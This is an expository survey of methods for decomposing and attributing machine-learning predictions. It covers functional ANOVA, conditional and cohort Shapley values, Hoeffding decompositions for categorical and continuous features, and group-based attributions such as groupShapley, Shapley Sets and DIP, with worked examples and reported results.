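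Accumulated local effects can also show a difference between two populations when the function is the same in both. Quintero and colleagues use f = x_1x_2 with independent features. In one population X_1 averages 1 and X_2 averages 0, and in the other X_1 averages 0 and X_2 averages a nonzero μ. The main effect of x_1 is zero in the first population and μx_1 in the second, so the method finds a difference of μ. They set partial dependence aside because they do not regard it as an additive decomposition. But the corrected recursion is an additive decomposition, and with independent features it gives the same terms as accumulated local effects and therefore the same error.

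The errors always cancel over the whole decomposition, because both sets of terms add up to the same function. They therefore don't affect a researcher who only wants to divide the gap into "different patients" and "different care". They can distort more detailed claims, such as that a hospital treats older patients better.

Quintero and colleagues prove that, for an additive function of independent features, the generalized functional ANOVA avoids these errors only if every main effect has the same average in both populations. For discrete features, under a smoothness condition, they prove that a decomposition always avoids these errors only if it does not depend on the distribution of the features. They conjecture the same for continuous features.

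Decomposing with a fixed uniform distribution would satisfy this condition, but it would again average over impossible cases. A compromise is to decompose both functions with the same distribution, such as that of the two populations pooled, so that identical functions have identical terms. However, the terms would no longer describe either population, and a model trained in one hospital would have to make predictions for patients whom only the other hospital admits.

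### Regions where the methods agree

Instead of choosing a method, one can look for groups of cases in which the choice makes little difference. *GRANITE* traces disagreement between explanations to two causes. Some methods give a feature its interactions in full and others give it only part of them or none, and some take account of dependence while others do not. In its example,

f = 3X_1X_2 + X_3 + 2X_4,

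X_2 and X_3 are 1 or −1 with equal probability, and X_4 tends to be high when X_3 = 1. The main effect of X_1 is zero, but its effect including the interaction with X_2 is 3x_1x_2. Among cases with X_2 = 1, both effects are 3x_1. The marginal and conditional main effects of X_4 differ because X_4 is correlated with X_3. Among cases with X_3 = 1, X_3 is fixed, so the two effects are equal.

The algorithm finds such groups by growing a decision tree. It tries many ways of splitting the cases on one feature, keeps the split that most reduces the disagreement between two chosen explanations, and repeats this within each part. On the Washington bicycle data, three levels of splits, which give at most eight regions, left 11 to 16 percent of the original disagreement between marginal and conditional curves, depending on the type of model. They left 3 to 4 percent of the disagreement between versions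 of the same curves with and without interactions. One split separated working days, when rentals peak at rush hour, from other days, when they peak in the afternoon.

The approach works best when effects change abruptly. If they change smoothly, the tree needs many regions, and an explanation with dozens of regions is hard to read. The experiments also reduced one source of disagreement at a time, so regions where marginal and conditional curves agree may still contain strong interactions.

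Splitting can also hide the disputed part of the effect. In the town, one split by floor area makes the marginal and conditional means coincide within each group, because only the number of rooms still varies there. But small houses cost 202 on average and large ones 394, and no regional explanation divides this gap of 192 between floor area and the extra rooms that larger houses have.

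## 2019–2026: Estimating the terms from data

In the examples so far, we knew how common every kind of case was. An analyst usually has only a table of cases and a model that returns a prediction for any input, and must estimate the terms from these. This is hard for two reasons.

The number of terms doubles with each added feature, and the Efron–Stein formula needs a conditional mean for every one of the 2^d sets.

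Conditional means also require cases that match on the features in S, and the number of matches falls quickly as S grows. Suppose ten independent features each take five equally common values, and the table has 10,000 cases. About 2,000 cases share a given value of one feature, 400 share a given pair of values, and 80 share a given triple. For six features, the expected number of matches is 0.64. A feature on a fine scale, such as income in cents, may have no exact matches even on its own.

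### Drawing the missing features from an estimated distribution

SHAP avoids the first obstacle by evaluating only some of the sets, and the second by using marginal means. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019), Aas, Jullum and Løland kept SHAP's selection of sets but returned to conditional means. They drew the missing features from an estimate of their distribution given the features in S, ran the model on the completed cases and averaged the predictions. They proposed three ways to estimate that distribution.

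The simplest method assumes that all features are jointly normal. It needs only their averages and covariances, from which a standard formula gives the distribution of any features given the others. For a Berlin flat one standard deviation larger than average, it would draw room counts scattered around 3.2, the value from the straight-line fit, including fractional counts such as 2.7.

The Gaussian copula method converts each feature's ranks to normal scores, draws the missing scores as before, and converts them back to values of the original feature. This preserves the distributions of skewed features such as income, but the method still assumes that the scores are jointly normal.

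The nearest-case method makes no assumption about the shape of the features' distribution. It computes the distance D between the case to be explained and each training case, using only the features in S, and weights that training case by exp(−D²/(2σ²)). The model then makes a prediction for each combination of the explained case's features in S and a training case's remaining features, and the estimate is the weighted average of these predictions. If σ is very large, all training cases count equally and the method reduces to SHAP's. If σ is small, only close matches count, which lowers the bias but makes the estimate noisy.

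In many of their experiments, Aas and colleagues set σ to 0.1, so a training case has a weight above about 1 percent only if its distance is below 0.3. If the features are normally distributed and the case being explained has the mean value of every feature, about 470 of 2,000 training cases are that close when S has one feature, 69 when it has three, and only 5 when it has six. They therefore also tried combining methods, using the nearest cases for sets of up to three features and one of the other two methods for larger sets.

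To measure errors, they simulated data and computed the true conditional Shapley values by numerical integration. With three features, they combined three distributions (normal, skewed with heavy tails, and two separate clusters) with linear regression and with boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees. They ran each experiment ten times, with 2,000 new training cases and 100 predictions to explain each time. For the linear model with normal features, all the new methods were more accurate than SHAP once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The normal method was generally best when the features were normal, and the nearest-cases method was best when they formed two clusters.

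The following errors are from an experiment with ten skewed, heavy-tailed features and boosted trees.

| Method | Mean absolute error of the Shapley values |
|---|---|
| SHAP, missing features drawn at random | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.526 |
| Normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Nearest cases | 0.307 |
| Nearest cases up to three features, copula above | 0.236 |
| Nearest cases up to three features, normal above | 0.199 |

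The combined method has about a sixth of SHAP's error. But the experiment measures error against the conditional values, so SHAP's error includes the difference between marginal and conditional credits.

Aas and colleagues also explained a model that predicts mortgage defaults from 28 features of customers' bank accounts. The combined method and SHAP gave similar values for two features that were almost independent of the others. They gave very different values for the highest balance in the checking account, which depends on many other features. Nobody knows the true values for the bank data, and Aas and colleagues assumed that the method that had performed best in the simulation was also the better one here.

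The article appeared in a journal in 2021, and the R package shapr implements its methods. According to Mase and colleagues, Frye and others trained a neural network that year to learn which combinations of features are plausible and to fill in missing features. Mase and colleagues object that this explains one black box with another, and that both approaches still run the model on combinations nobody has observed.

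### Averaging over observed cases only

Mase and colleagues' method, cohort Shapley, uses no artificial cases. The analyst decides which values of each feature count as similar. The cohort for a set S consists of all cases that are similar to the explained case on every feature in S, and the value of S is the average prediction over that cohort. The cohort always includes the explained case, so the average always exists. If similarity means falling into the same category, the results are conditional Shapley values for the categorised features, with the data table as the population.

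They illustrate the method with f = x_1 − 2x_2 and three binary features. In the case being explained, all three features are 0, so the output is 0. If all eight combinations are equally common, the average output is −0.5, and the credits are −0.5, +1 and 0. If (1, 1, 0) never occurs and the other seven combinations are equally common, x_3 receives a credit of 2/63, or about 0.03, although f does not use it. The overall average is then −3/7, and the average among cases with x_3 = 0 is −1/3, so learning x_3 first raises the estimate by 2/21. Learning it later changes nothing, and it comes first in a third of all orders, so its credit is a third of 2/21.

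Because the method only averages numbers attached to cases, it does not need access to the model, and it can explain errors as well as predictions. Mase and colleagues applied it to 5,278 defendants in Florida whom the COMPAS program had rated. The data record race, gender, three age bands, five bands of prior arrests and whether the charge was a felony, which makes 120 combinations with an average of 44 defendants each. The part of the difference between actual and predicted outcomes credited to race averaged +0.054 for white defendants and −0.036 for black defendants, so the program tended to underestimate the risk for white defendants and overestimate it for black defendants. Mase and colleagues add that these data are probably inadequate for judging the program's merits.

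The results depend heavily on the choice of categories. If a table included a customer number unique to each person, every cohort based on it would contain only the explained case. The cohort's average would then equal that case's prediction, and the customer number would seem to explain everything. Wide categories prevent this but merge cases that the model treats differently. Mase and colleagues cite studies in related problems that found little benefit beyond five to ten categories per feature. The exact calculation still grows exponentially with the number of features, but sampling the orders in which features are added can approximate it.

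### Dividing by the probability

Averaging over similar cases estimates conditional means, but not the terms of the generalized functional ANOVA. Baptiste Ferrere, a researcher at the French electricity company EDF, and several co-authors have found explicit building blocks for those terms, first for yes-or-no features.

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025) show in *Multivariate Bernoulli Hoeffding Decomposition* that, when the features are binary, each term f_S is a constant times a single function that depends on the set S. This function is a fraction whose numerator is a product of plus and minus signs, one for each feature in S, and whose denominator is the joint probability of the values those features take.

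The town with four kinds of house is an example. Let s_1 be +1 for large houses and −1 for small ones, and s_2 be +1 for four rooms and −1 for two. Half the houses are large and half have four rooms, so the blocks are

e_1 = s_1/0.5

e_2 = s_2/0.5

e_12 = s_1 s_2 / (share of houses of that kind).

The block for the pair is 1/0.45 = 2.22 for the two common kinds of house and −1/0.05 = −20 for the two rare kinds. Dividing by the probability cancels each kind's weight in the average, so among large houses the +1 and −1 cancel and the block averages to zero. Multiplying the three blocks by 40, 10 and 0.9 gives the terms of the generalized functional ANOVA from the earlier section. A pair term is therefore always largest where cases are rarest, which makes it hard to estimate.

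Finding the multipliers requires solving 2^d linear equations, one per set, so the first obstacle remains. The method also assumes that every combination of answers occurs.

Ferrere and colleagues used it to check what goes wrong if an analyst treats dependent features as independent. Their model returns the sign of a weighted sum of ten yes-or-no features plus a small constant, and they created the features by checking whether correlated normal variables were below zero. The errors in the importance indices added up to 12 percent of the indices' total size when the correlation between the normal variables was 0.1, 51 percent when it was 0.5, and 145 percent when it was 0.9. The weights sum to zero, so the output is +1 whenever all ten features agree. At a correlation of 0.9 this happens in about six out of ten cases, and the variance of the output is about half of what it would be with independent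 features.

They also reduced a decision tree for 8,124 mushrooms to five yes-or-no rules, which correctly classified 98.7 percent of the test mushrooms as edible or poisonous. Whether a mushroom has a smell accounts for 78 percent of the variance of the rules' output, and the type of stalk root accounts for 17 percent. The formula multiplies rules together, but the pair terms are almost zero because one rule gives the same answer for 91 percent of mushrooms and another does so for 99 percent.

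### Categories and missing combinations

Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues extended the blocks to features with any number of categories in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026). A feature with N categories needs N − 1 factors. Each factor is +1 for one category, −1 for the last category and 0 for all others. A block for S is the product of one factor for each feature in S, divided by the probability of the values in S. If every combination of categories occurs, there are as many blocks as combinations, and the terms are unique.

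Most tables contain only a small fraction of the possible combinations, so there are more blocks than observed cases. The same function can then be written in many ways. Ferrere and colleagues go through the blocks in order, from the constant to the main effects to the pairs, and keep each one only if the blocks before it cannot reproduce it. In one test, X_3 was a copy of X_2 and the model was the sign of X_1 − X_2 + 0.5X_3. The procedure kept X_2 and dropped X_3, although the model uses both. If the columns had been in the opposite order, X_3 would have received the whole effect.

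They state that the blocks satisfy hierarchical orthogonality whatever combinations are missing, but this is true for main effects and not for interactions. If the town had no large houses with two rooms, the block for the pair would be positive for every large house, with no negative values to cancel the positive ones. Their proof sums over all combinations of the categories involved, including those that never occur. In sparse tables the interactions may therefore overlap with the main effects.

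The method is fast when low-order terms are enough. For a model trained on the mushroom data with all 22 original features, 86 blocks without interactions reproduced the predictions almost perfectly in 0.3 seconds. Main effects explained 45 percent of the variance for a model trained on positions in the game Connect Four, and 36 percent for one that predicts the winner of a video game match.

For a model that classifies poker hands, main effects explained only 0.3 percent, because a single card reveals almost nothing about whether the hand contains a pair or a flush. With 5,000 blocks, including interactions, the method assigned about ten times as much importance to the cards' ranks as to their suits, consistent with the fact that most hands depend only on ranks.

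The largest test used 60,000 black-and-white images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each. The function to explain was a neural network's estimate of the probability that the digit is a 3. Main effects took 10 seconds to compute and explained 54 percent of the variance, while 10,000 blocks took 15 minutes and explained 86 percent. To keep the search short, Ferrere and colleagues looked for interactions only between neighbouring pixels.

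### Tree ensembles

The form of the model can also limit the number of terms. In a tree of depth two, each leaf depends on at most two features. An ensemble of such trees, such as a random forest or boosted trees, is therefore a sum of functions of one or two features, and its generalized functional ANOVA has no terms for three or more. With 20 features, this leaves 211 terms out of more than a million.

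Clément Bénard's TreeHFD (2025) estimates the main effects and pair terms of tree ensembles directly from a sample, whereas an earlier method by Lengerich and others required the density of the data. According to Ferrere and colleagues, TreeHFD is computationally limited to shallow trees and assumes that every leaf contains data, which rules out tables with many missing combinations.

They compared the two methods on ensembles of 100 trees of depth two, trained on 10,000 simulated cases with between two and ten features. Both methods reproduced the ensembles perfectly. Bénard's measure of the remaining overlap between a term and the terms for subsets of its features was at most 0.009 for TreeHFD and practically zero for the explicit formula. The mean squared difference between their Shapley values was at most 0.0006, so the choice of method makes little difference for shallow trees and complete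 data.

### Continuous features

For continuous features, Ferrere and colleagues replaced the plus and minus signs with polynomials and the probabilities with densities. They assume that every feature lies between −1 and 1. Take functions φ of one variable that integrate to zero over this interval, such as x, (3x² − 1)/2 and (5x³ − 3x)/2. A block for the set S is

b_S(x_S) = (product of φ_j(x_j) over all j in S) / p_S(x_S),

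where p_S is the joint density of the features in S.

To prove hierarchical orthogonality, let T be a strict subset of S and g any function of the features in T. The expected product is an integral weighted by the density p_S:

E[b_S(X_S) g(X_T)] = ∫ (product of φ_j(x_j)) / p_S(x_S) × g(x_T) × p_S(x_S) dx_S.

The density cancels and leaves

∫ (product of φ_j(x_j)) × g(x_T) dx_S.

Let i be a feature in S but not in T. Only the factor φ_i(x_i) depends on x_i, and it integrates to zero, so the expression is zero. This holds for any positive density, whether or not the features are independent.

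For example, let two features have the joint density (1 + 0.5x_1x_2)/4. Each feature has a uniform marginal density of 1/2, so their first blocks are 2x_1 and 2x_2, respectively. The first block for the pair is 4x_1x_2/(1 + 0.5x_1x_2). Multiplying this block by the density of X_2 given x_1, which is (1 + 0.5x_1x_2)/2, gives 2x_1x_2. This integrates to zero over x_2 for every x_1.

Ferrere and colleagues also prove that, if the joint density lies between two positive constants, every function of finite variance is a sum of such blocks in exactly one way, and small changes in the function cause only small changes in the coefficients. Dividing a function of the features in S by p_S gives another function of the same features, so the division affects only the parts for S and its subsets. The proof therefore undoes the division by starting with the largest set and working down.

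The term f_S is a weighted sum of the blocks for S, so the terms can be estimated by least squares, choosing the coefficients that bring the sum of all the blocks as close as possible to the model's predictions. Ferrere and colleagues map each feature to the interval from −1 to 1 and estimate the densities of single features and pairs with polynomials. They then compute the blocks for all cases, use a selection procedure to discard blocks that add little, and fit the rest. They use polynomials up to degree ten and no terms involving more than two features.

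### Results on simulated and real data

In a simulation with three features and known terms, the method recovered the true main effects from 10,000 cases and assigned almost no effect to a feature that the function does not use. SHAP and TreeHFD also came close. But the correlation between the features was only 0.17, and methods that disagree under strong dependence give similar results at that level. In a second simulation, Ferrere and colleagues transformed normal variables with correlation 0.5 to lie in the interval, and all methods again came close to the true main effects.

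They checked orthogonality by computing the cosine of the angle between terms. Over 100 runs with 100,000 samples each, the average absolute cosine was between 0.002 and 0.003 in the first simulation and at most 0.009 in the second. They computed these cosines from the known terms, whose theoretical cosine in the first simulation is zero. Sampling noise alone would produce about 0.0025 with 100,000 samples. The check therefore supports the theorem but does not show how close to orthogonal estimated terms are. On real data, the largest cosine between an estimated interaction and one of its main effects was 0.096, an angle of 84.5 degrees instead of 90.

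The real data were six public tabular datasets. In the next table, order 1 includes only main effects, and order 2 adds pairs. The percentage is the share of the variance of the model's predictions that the terms reproduce, and the time is the total for all cases on a laptop.

| Data | Cases | Features | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals | 17,379 | 8 | order 2, 92%, 9.8 s | order 2, 91%, 5.7 s |
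| California house prices | 20,640 | 8 | order 2, 86%, 11.0 s | order 1, 88%, 0.1 s |
| Census income | 48,842 | 14 | order 1, 91%, 0.6 s | order 1, 94%, 0.6 s |
| Stability of an electrical grid | 10,000 | 12 | order 2, 89%, 1.4 s | order 2, 95%, 1.4 s |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | order 2, 85%, 0.2 s | order 2, 99%, 0.2 s |
| Superconductors | 21,263 | 81 | order 1, 86%, 3.5 s | order 1, 89%, 3.5 s |

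Ferrere and colleagues conclude that low-order terms capture most of what these models do. The figures support this, but they do not show how much the pairwise terms add, because each model appears at only one order. Ferrere and colleagues also measure the fit on the same cases they used to estimate the coefficients. For the diabetes data, the selection procedure starts with 741 blocks for 768 cases, so a close fit is weak evidence.

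Most of the 14 percent missing for the boosted trees could be estimation error, so the missing share does not measure interactions among three or more features. Ferrere and colleagues also applied the method to neural networks that are sums of single-feature functions by design. Main effects should reproduce such a model completely. They did for the grid and diabetes data, but reached only 94 percent for California house prices. On the house-price data, a model built from main effects and ten pair terms reached 89 percent at order 2.

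To compare the results with SHAP, they ranked the features of five tables by the average size of their main effects and by the average size of their SHAP credits. The rank correlations averaged 0.91 with TreeSHAP for the boosted trees, and 0.93 with two other versions of SHAP for the neural networks. The lowest was 0.76, for the boosted trees on the bicycle data. For that model, the day of the week has 1.5 percent of the total importance by its main effect and 9.9 percent by TreeSHAP. The day affects when people rent bicycles more than how many they rent, and SHAP credits include a share of this interaction between day and hour, while main effects leave it out.

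They give no running times for SHAP, so the speed of the two approaches cannot be compared directly. However, they reduced the number of background cases for SHAP from 200 to 50 on three of the tables for computational reasons.

### Limits of the least-squares method

Ferrere and colleagues call the method a proof of concept and name the lack of a statistical analysis as its main limitation. They do not derive a convergence rate, the speed at which the error shrinks as the number of cases grows. Stone's rate for sums of low-order terms does not provide one for this method, because the blocks here contain estimated densities, and nobody has worked out how errors in the densities affect the terms.

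Ordinary data also violate the assumption that the density stays above a positive constant. After the squeezing step, even a normally distributed feature has a density that falls to zero at both ends of the interval. The density is also zero at combinations of feature values that cannot occur. The method therefore replaces every estimated density below a threshold, usually 0.01, with the threshold. This prevents division by numbers near zero, but the density then no longer cancels exactly.

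Ferrere and colleagues argue that the estimate only has to capture the broad shape of the density, but a local error can still distort the terms. Suppose an analyst estimates that 10 percent of the town's houses are large with two rooms, when the true share is 5 percent, and that 40 percent are large with four rooms, when the true share is 45 percent. Among large houses, the block for the pair then averages 0.9/0.4 − 0.1/0.1 = 1.25 instead of zero, so the interaction absorbs part of the effect of floor area.

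Leaving out higher-order terms can also distort the terms that remain, because f_12 may be correlated with functions of a third feature. Let X_1 and X_2 be independent and equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let f = X_1X_2. A third feature, X_3, which the model does not use, equals X_1X_2 in 90 percent of cases and −X_1X_2 in the rest. The full decomposition assigns all of f to the pair {1, 2}. A least-squares fit with only main effects gives X_3 a main effect of 0.8x_3, which explains 64 percent of the variance of f.

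An analyst can look for this problem by adding the pairs and checking whether the main effects change. With the eight features of the bicycle data, polynomials up to degree ten give a manageable 2,881 blocks at order 2. The 81 features of the superconductor data would give 324,811 blocks for 21,263 cases, unless the analyst first merged features into groups.

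## 2021–2026: Credit for groups of features

Merging features into groups is the most direct way to reduce the number of terms. If an analyst sorts the 81 features of the superconductor data into five groups, the decomposition over groups has 32 terms, however many features each group contains. Grouping can also handle dependence between features. If floor area and number of rooms form one group called size, the analyst does not have to decide how much of their shared effect belongs to each.

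### Each group as one variable

Nothing in the Efron–Stein formula requires a variable to be a single number. A variable can also be a list of numbers, such as a house's floor area and room count together. So we can divide the features into groups, treat each group as one variable, and apply the formula to the groups. For a set U of groups, let m_U be the average output among cases that share the values of all features in those groups. Then

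F_U = sum over all subsets V of U of (−1)^(|U|−|V|) m_V,

where |U| now counts groups.

Each group term is a sum of ordinary feature terms. Say that a set of features touches a group if it contains at least one of the group's members. Then

F_U = sum of f_T over all sets T that touch every group in U and no other group.

To prove this, we write G_U for the right-hand side and sum G_V over all subsets V of U. Each set T of features from the groups in U intersects exactly the groups in one V, so each f_T appears once. The total is the sum of the terms for all subsets of those features, which is the conditional mean m_U. The group terms F_V also sum to m_U, and these partial sums determine the terms one after another, starting from the constant, so G_U = F_U. The argument uses only the partial sums, so it holds for any dependence within or between groups.

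The group terms are orthogonal if the groups are independent of one another, however strongly the features within a group depend on each other. The earlier proof for independent variables applies with each group's list of features in place of a single number. The variances of the group terms then add up to the variance of f, and the Efron–Stein inequality holds with one leave-out error per group.

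### Two correlated features and an independent one

Take f = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_3, where all three features are standard normal, X_1 and X_2 have correlation 0.5, and X_3 is independent of both. Put the correlated features in group A = {1, 2} and the third in group B = {3}. If we know x_1 and x_2, the product X_1X_3 averages to zero, so m_A = x_1 + x_2. If we know only x_3, everything averages to zero. The group terms are

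F_A = x_1 + x_2

F_B = 0

F_AB = x_1x_3.

Their variances are 3, 0 and 1, which add up to 4, the variance of f. Group A accounts for 75 percent of the variance and the interaction for 25 percent, but the breakdown by feature is less tidy.

| Features | Term | Variance | Part of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x_1 | 2.25 | F_A |
| 2 | 1.5x_2 | 2.25 | F_A |
| 1 and 2 | −0.5x_1 − 0.5x_2 | 0.75 | F_A |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | F_B |
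| 1 and 3 | x_1x_3 | 1 | F_AB |
| 2 and 3 | 0.5x_2x_3 | 0.25 | F_AB |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5x_2x_3 | 0.25 | F_AB |

The function contains no product of x_2 and x_3, but the formula produces one because x_2 carries information about x_1. The three-way term cancels this product. The interaction between features 1 and 2 is also spurious, and it cancels the excess in their main effects. Both cancellations happen inside a single group term, so neither appears in the group decomposition. The variances of the feature terms add up to 6.75 instead of 4.

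### A group's credit and its members' credits

Applied to groups, the Shapley rule splits each group term equally among the groups in it. Group A receives x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_3 and group B receives 0.5x_1x_3. One might expect the same result from computing a Shapley value for each feature and adding up those of features 1 and 2. But that sum is

x_1 + x_2 + 0.5x_1x_3 − x_2x_3/12.

The three-way term causes the gap. Features 1 and 2 are two of its three features, so together they receive two thirds of it, but groups A and B each get half of any term they share. The difference is one sixth of −0.5x_2x_3. The two calculations can disagree whenever a term contains more features from one group than from another.

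In 1977, the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed a rule that credits single members so that their credits add up to the group totals. It averages only over the orders in which the members of each group arrive consecutively. For x_1 = 1, x_2 = 2 and x_3 = 1.5, the output is 4.5, and the three rules give the following credits.

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Features 1 and 2 together | Feature 3 |
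|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of features | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Shapley values of groups | | | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Owen values | 1.125 | 2.625 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

Using marginal means removes the spurious products, and the members' Shapley values then add up to 3.75 in this example. But a group's value can differ from the sum of its members' values even when the features are independent. For f = X_1X_2X_3 with three independent features of mean zero, each feature gets a third of the output. If features 1 and 2 form a group, the group and feature 3 each get half, although the function and the population are the same.

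### groupShapley

In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proposed explaining predictions by Shapley values of groups of features, using conditional means. Their main reason was to reduce computation. With 50 features in five groups, the number of sets to evaluate falls by a factor of 2^45, or about 35 trillion. The saving applies only to the number of conditional means. Each mean conditions on whole groups of features at once, so matching cases are as scarce as before.

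They prove that a group's value equals the sum of its members' values if the groups are independent and f is a sum of functions that each use only one group. In the example above, the groups are independent, but f is not a sum of this kind.

To see how much the two calculations differ when the conditions fail, they simulated ten normal features with a common correlation between 0 and 0.9, sorted into three groups or five pairs. They compared the two sets of values for 100 cases, using several functions scaled to a standard deviation of 1. For linear functions, the difference grew with the correlation. Adding products of two features from different groups did not increase it. That fits the argument above, because both calculations split such a product in half when the features are independent.

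For a function made of cosines and nonlinear interactions between groups, they report a large difference between the two calculations even at correlation zero. The exact values cannot differ there, because every interaction in the function involves just two features, one from each of two groups, and the two calculations must agree for such a function when the features are independent. The gap probably comes from the simulation, which estimated each conditional mean from 1,000 random draws.

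In another experiment, they fixed the correlation within groups at 0.87 and varied the correlation between groups. The difference was small when the correlation between groups was small, no matter how strongly the members of each group were correlated.

Their main application is a random forest that predicts whether a car insurance customer will make a claim. They trained it on 10,302 customers and grouped the features into personal information, track record and car information. The average predicted probability of a claim is 27 percent. For a father of two with one recent claim, a revoked licence and ten penalty points, the track record raises the prediction most. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, personal information lowers the prediction, while the track record and, to a lesser extent, the car raise it.

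These groups make sense to a customer, but they are unlikely to be independent, since income affects what car someone drives. Because the method uses conditional means, the credit for the car can include the effects of owner characteristics correlated with it, such as income.

*Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, a workshop paper by Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas from the same year, applies the method to much larger inputs. One dataset has the activity of 22,283 genes in 127 people, of whom 59 have Crohn's disease, 26 have ulcerative colitis and 42 are healthy. They kept the 6,965 genes that belong to at least one of 50 published gene sets and trained a model on 100 people to tell the sick from the healthy. The model used 45 genes from 23 of the sets, which became the groups.

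In the 27 people held out for testing, the credits of some sets differed between the two diseases, even though the model was not given each patient's disease. The medical literature supports some of these differences. But Jullum and colleagues looked for support only after seeing the results, and they had 23 sets to choose from and few patients with each disease. The example therefore shows that the method can run on such data more than it establishes anything about the diseases.

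Their other example explains a neural network that predicts mortgage defaults from a year of daily bank balances. They divided the year into quarters and gave each quarter credit for its effect on the prediction. Single days make poor features because balances on neighbouring days are almost identical, and a quarter is a natural unit for a reader. For one customer with a volatile first quarter, the steady decline in the last two quarters raised the predicted risk most.

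### Grouping by dependence

Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, form groups from the data instead, aiming to make the conditional and marginal versions agree. Independent groups, like independent features, have equal conditional and marginal means, so their group credits are the same in both versions. The sums of the members' credits can still differ. In the case above, the credits of features 1 and 2 add up to 3.5 with conditional means and 3.75 with marginal means, although the groups are independent.

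To find the groups, they measure the dependence between two features by the maximal information coefficient. They lay a grid over the features' scatter plot, calculate how much knowing a point's row reduces uncertainty about its column, and scale this by the size of the grid to get a score. The coefficient is the highest score over all grids. It is at most 1, and is zero only if the features are independent. A clustering algorithm then merges the most dependent features step by step, up to a chosen threshold.

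They tested this on seven simulated features. The first is a uniformly distributed number, and the next three are its square, its sine and its half, each with some noise added. The fifth is independent of all the others, and the last two are the coordinates of points near a circle. Clustering with the new coefficient recovered these three groups. Clustering with ordinary correlation joined only the number and its half, because the other relationships are not linear.

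Grouping also made explanations more stable. Two models can give nearly the same predictions but different marginal credits if they use correlated features differently. To measure this, Miroshnikov and colleagues simulated two features that nearly determine each other and a third that is independent of them. The true function, 3X_2X_3, uses only one of the dependent pair. They trained five boosted-tree models on 25,000 cases each, with slightly different amounts of noise in the dependent features, and compared the models' marginal credits with those of the true function.

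All five models predicted well, with an average distance from the true function of between 0.056 and 0.071, where the function has a size of 1.37. But the credits for the unused feature X_1 were off by 0.674 in the model trained without noise, which relied on both features, and by 0.067 in the model trained with the most noise. After grouping the dependent pair, the error in the pair's credit was between 0.027 and 0.044 for all five models.

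The coefficient compares features two at a time, so a threshold on it cannot guarantee that the resulting groups are nearly independent. Suppose each of two groups has ten standard normal features that are independent within the group, and every feature in one group has a correlation of 0.05 with every feature in the other. No pair would look dependent, yet the sums of the two groups have a correlation of 0.5 because a hundred small covariances add up.

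### Grouping by the form of the model

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, look for groups of features between which f has no interactions. Their test checks whether the value of two sets of features together differs from the sum of their separate values by more than a threshold. The algorithm tests the first feature against all the others. If it finds an interaction, it splits the others in half, tests each half, and continues until it has found the features responsible. The number of tests grows roughly as d log d for d features.

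When groups don't interact, their Shapley values are easy to compute. A group adds the same amount in whatever order the groups are added, so its Shapley value is the change in the expected output when we learn only that group's values. If f = X_1 + 2X_2X_3 and the features are independent with mean zero, each feature has a Shapley value of 1 at (1, 1, 1). Sivill and Flach's method instead gives 1 to the first feature and 2 to the other two as a pair, which shows that they act together.

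Their first experiment used three functions of seven independent features. The method found the right groups and had zero error, while ordinary Shapley values had average errors of 0.34, 1.14 and 0.54. But the experiment defined the correct answer as giving every feature the full value of its group, so any method that divides an interaction among its members was bound to score badly.

In a more informative experiment, the researchers trained boosted trees on a linear function of five features, two of them dependent. They then added a copy of one feature without changing the target. The error of the conditional Shapley values rose from 0.073 to 0.150, because the copy took credit from the original. The error of Shapley Sets rose only from 0.071 to 0.074, because the method grouped the copy with the original.

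The groups the method finds depend on whether it uses marginal or conditional means. For f = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_3, marginal means put features 1 and 3 together and leave feature 2 alone. Conditional means also treat dependence as an interaction, so if features 1 and 2 are dependent, all three features end up in one group that receives the whole output. Sivill and Flach describe this as a limitation for functions such as X_1X_2X_3. With conditional means, it can happen to any function whose features all depend on one another, which is common in tables of houses or patients. Sivill and Flach also found that the groups from conditional means varied a lot with the threshold.

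### Separating interaction from dependence

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, accept that two groups of features may both interact and depend on each other. Their method, DIP, measures the two effects separately. It concerns how well features predict an outcome, but it works the same way for a model's output.

Let v(A) be the variance that group A explains alone, and v(B) the same for B. Then find the best approximation of f by a function of A plus a function of B, written g_A + g_B. The remainder h is the interaction. It averages to zero given either group, which is hierarchical orthogonality with groups in place of features. The variance of f is

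Var(f) = v(A) + v(B) + Var(h) − D,

where D measures dependence:

D = Var(E[g_A | X_B]) + Var(E[g_B | X_A]) + 2 Cov(g_A, g_B).

The first two parts of D are the variation in each group's function that the other group could predict. The covariance shows whether the two functions tend to rise and fall together. The table applies the method to f = X_1 + X_2 + X_1X_3 for each of the three ways to split the three features into two groups.

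| Groups | First group alone | Second group alone | Interaction, Var(h) | Dependence, −D | Var(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3} | 3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 4 |
| {1, 3} and {2} | 3.25 | 2.25 | 0 | −1.5 | 4 |
| {1} and {2, 3} | 2.25 | 2.5 | +0.75 | −1.5 | 4 |

Grouping features by dependence leaves only interaction between the groups, while grouping them by the form of the model leaves only dependence between them. The grouping in the last row follows neither, so its groups are dependent and also interact. Applying the Efron–Stein formula to the groups in either of the last two rows would give terms whose variances add up to 6.25.

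König and colleagues show that the effects of interaction and dependence on explained variance can cancel out. Let the outcome be X_1 + X_2 + cX_1X_2 for two standard normal features. If c is zero and the features are independent, each explains half of the variance. If c is √6 and the correlation is 0.5, each still explains exactly half, because the interaction adds 26 percent and the dependence removes the same amount. Methods that use only the variance explained by each set of features, including Shapley effects, cannot distinguish these two cases.

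Dependence can also make two features more useful together than apart. In another of their examples, homework adds four points to an exam result and a review session adds two, but students who did their homework tend to skip the session. Attendance alone does not help to predict the result, because the session's benefit is cancelled by the attendees' tendency not to have done their homework. Attendance does improve the prediction once homework is also known.

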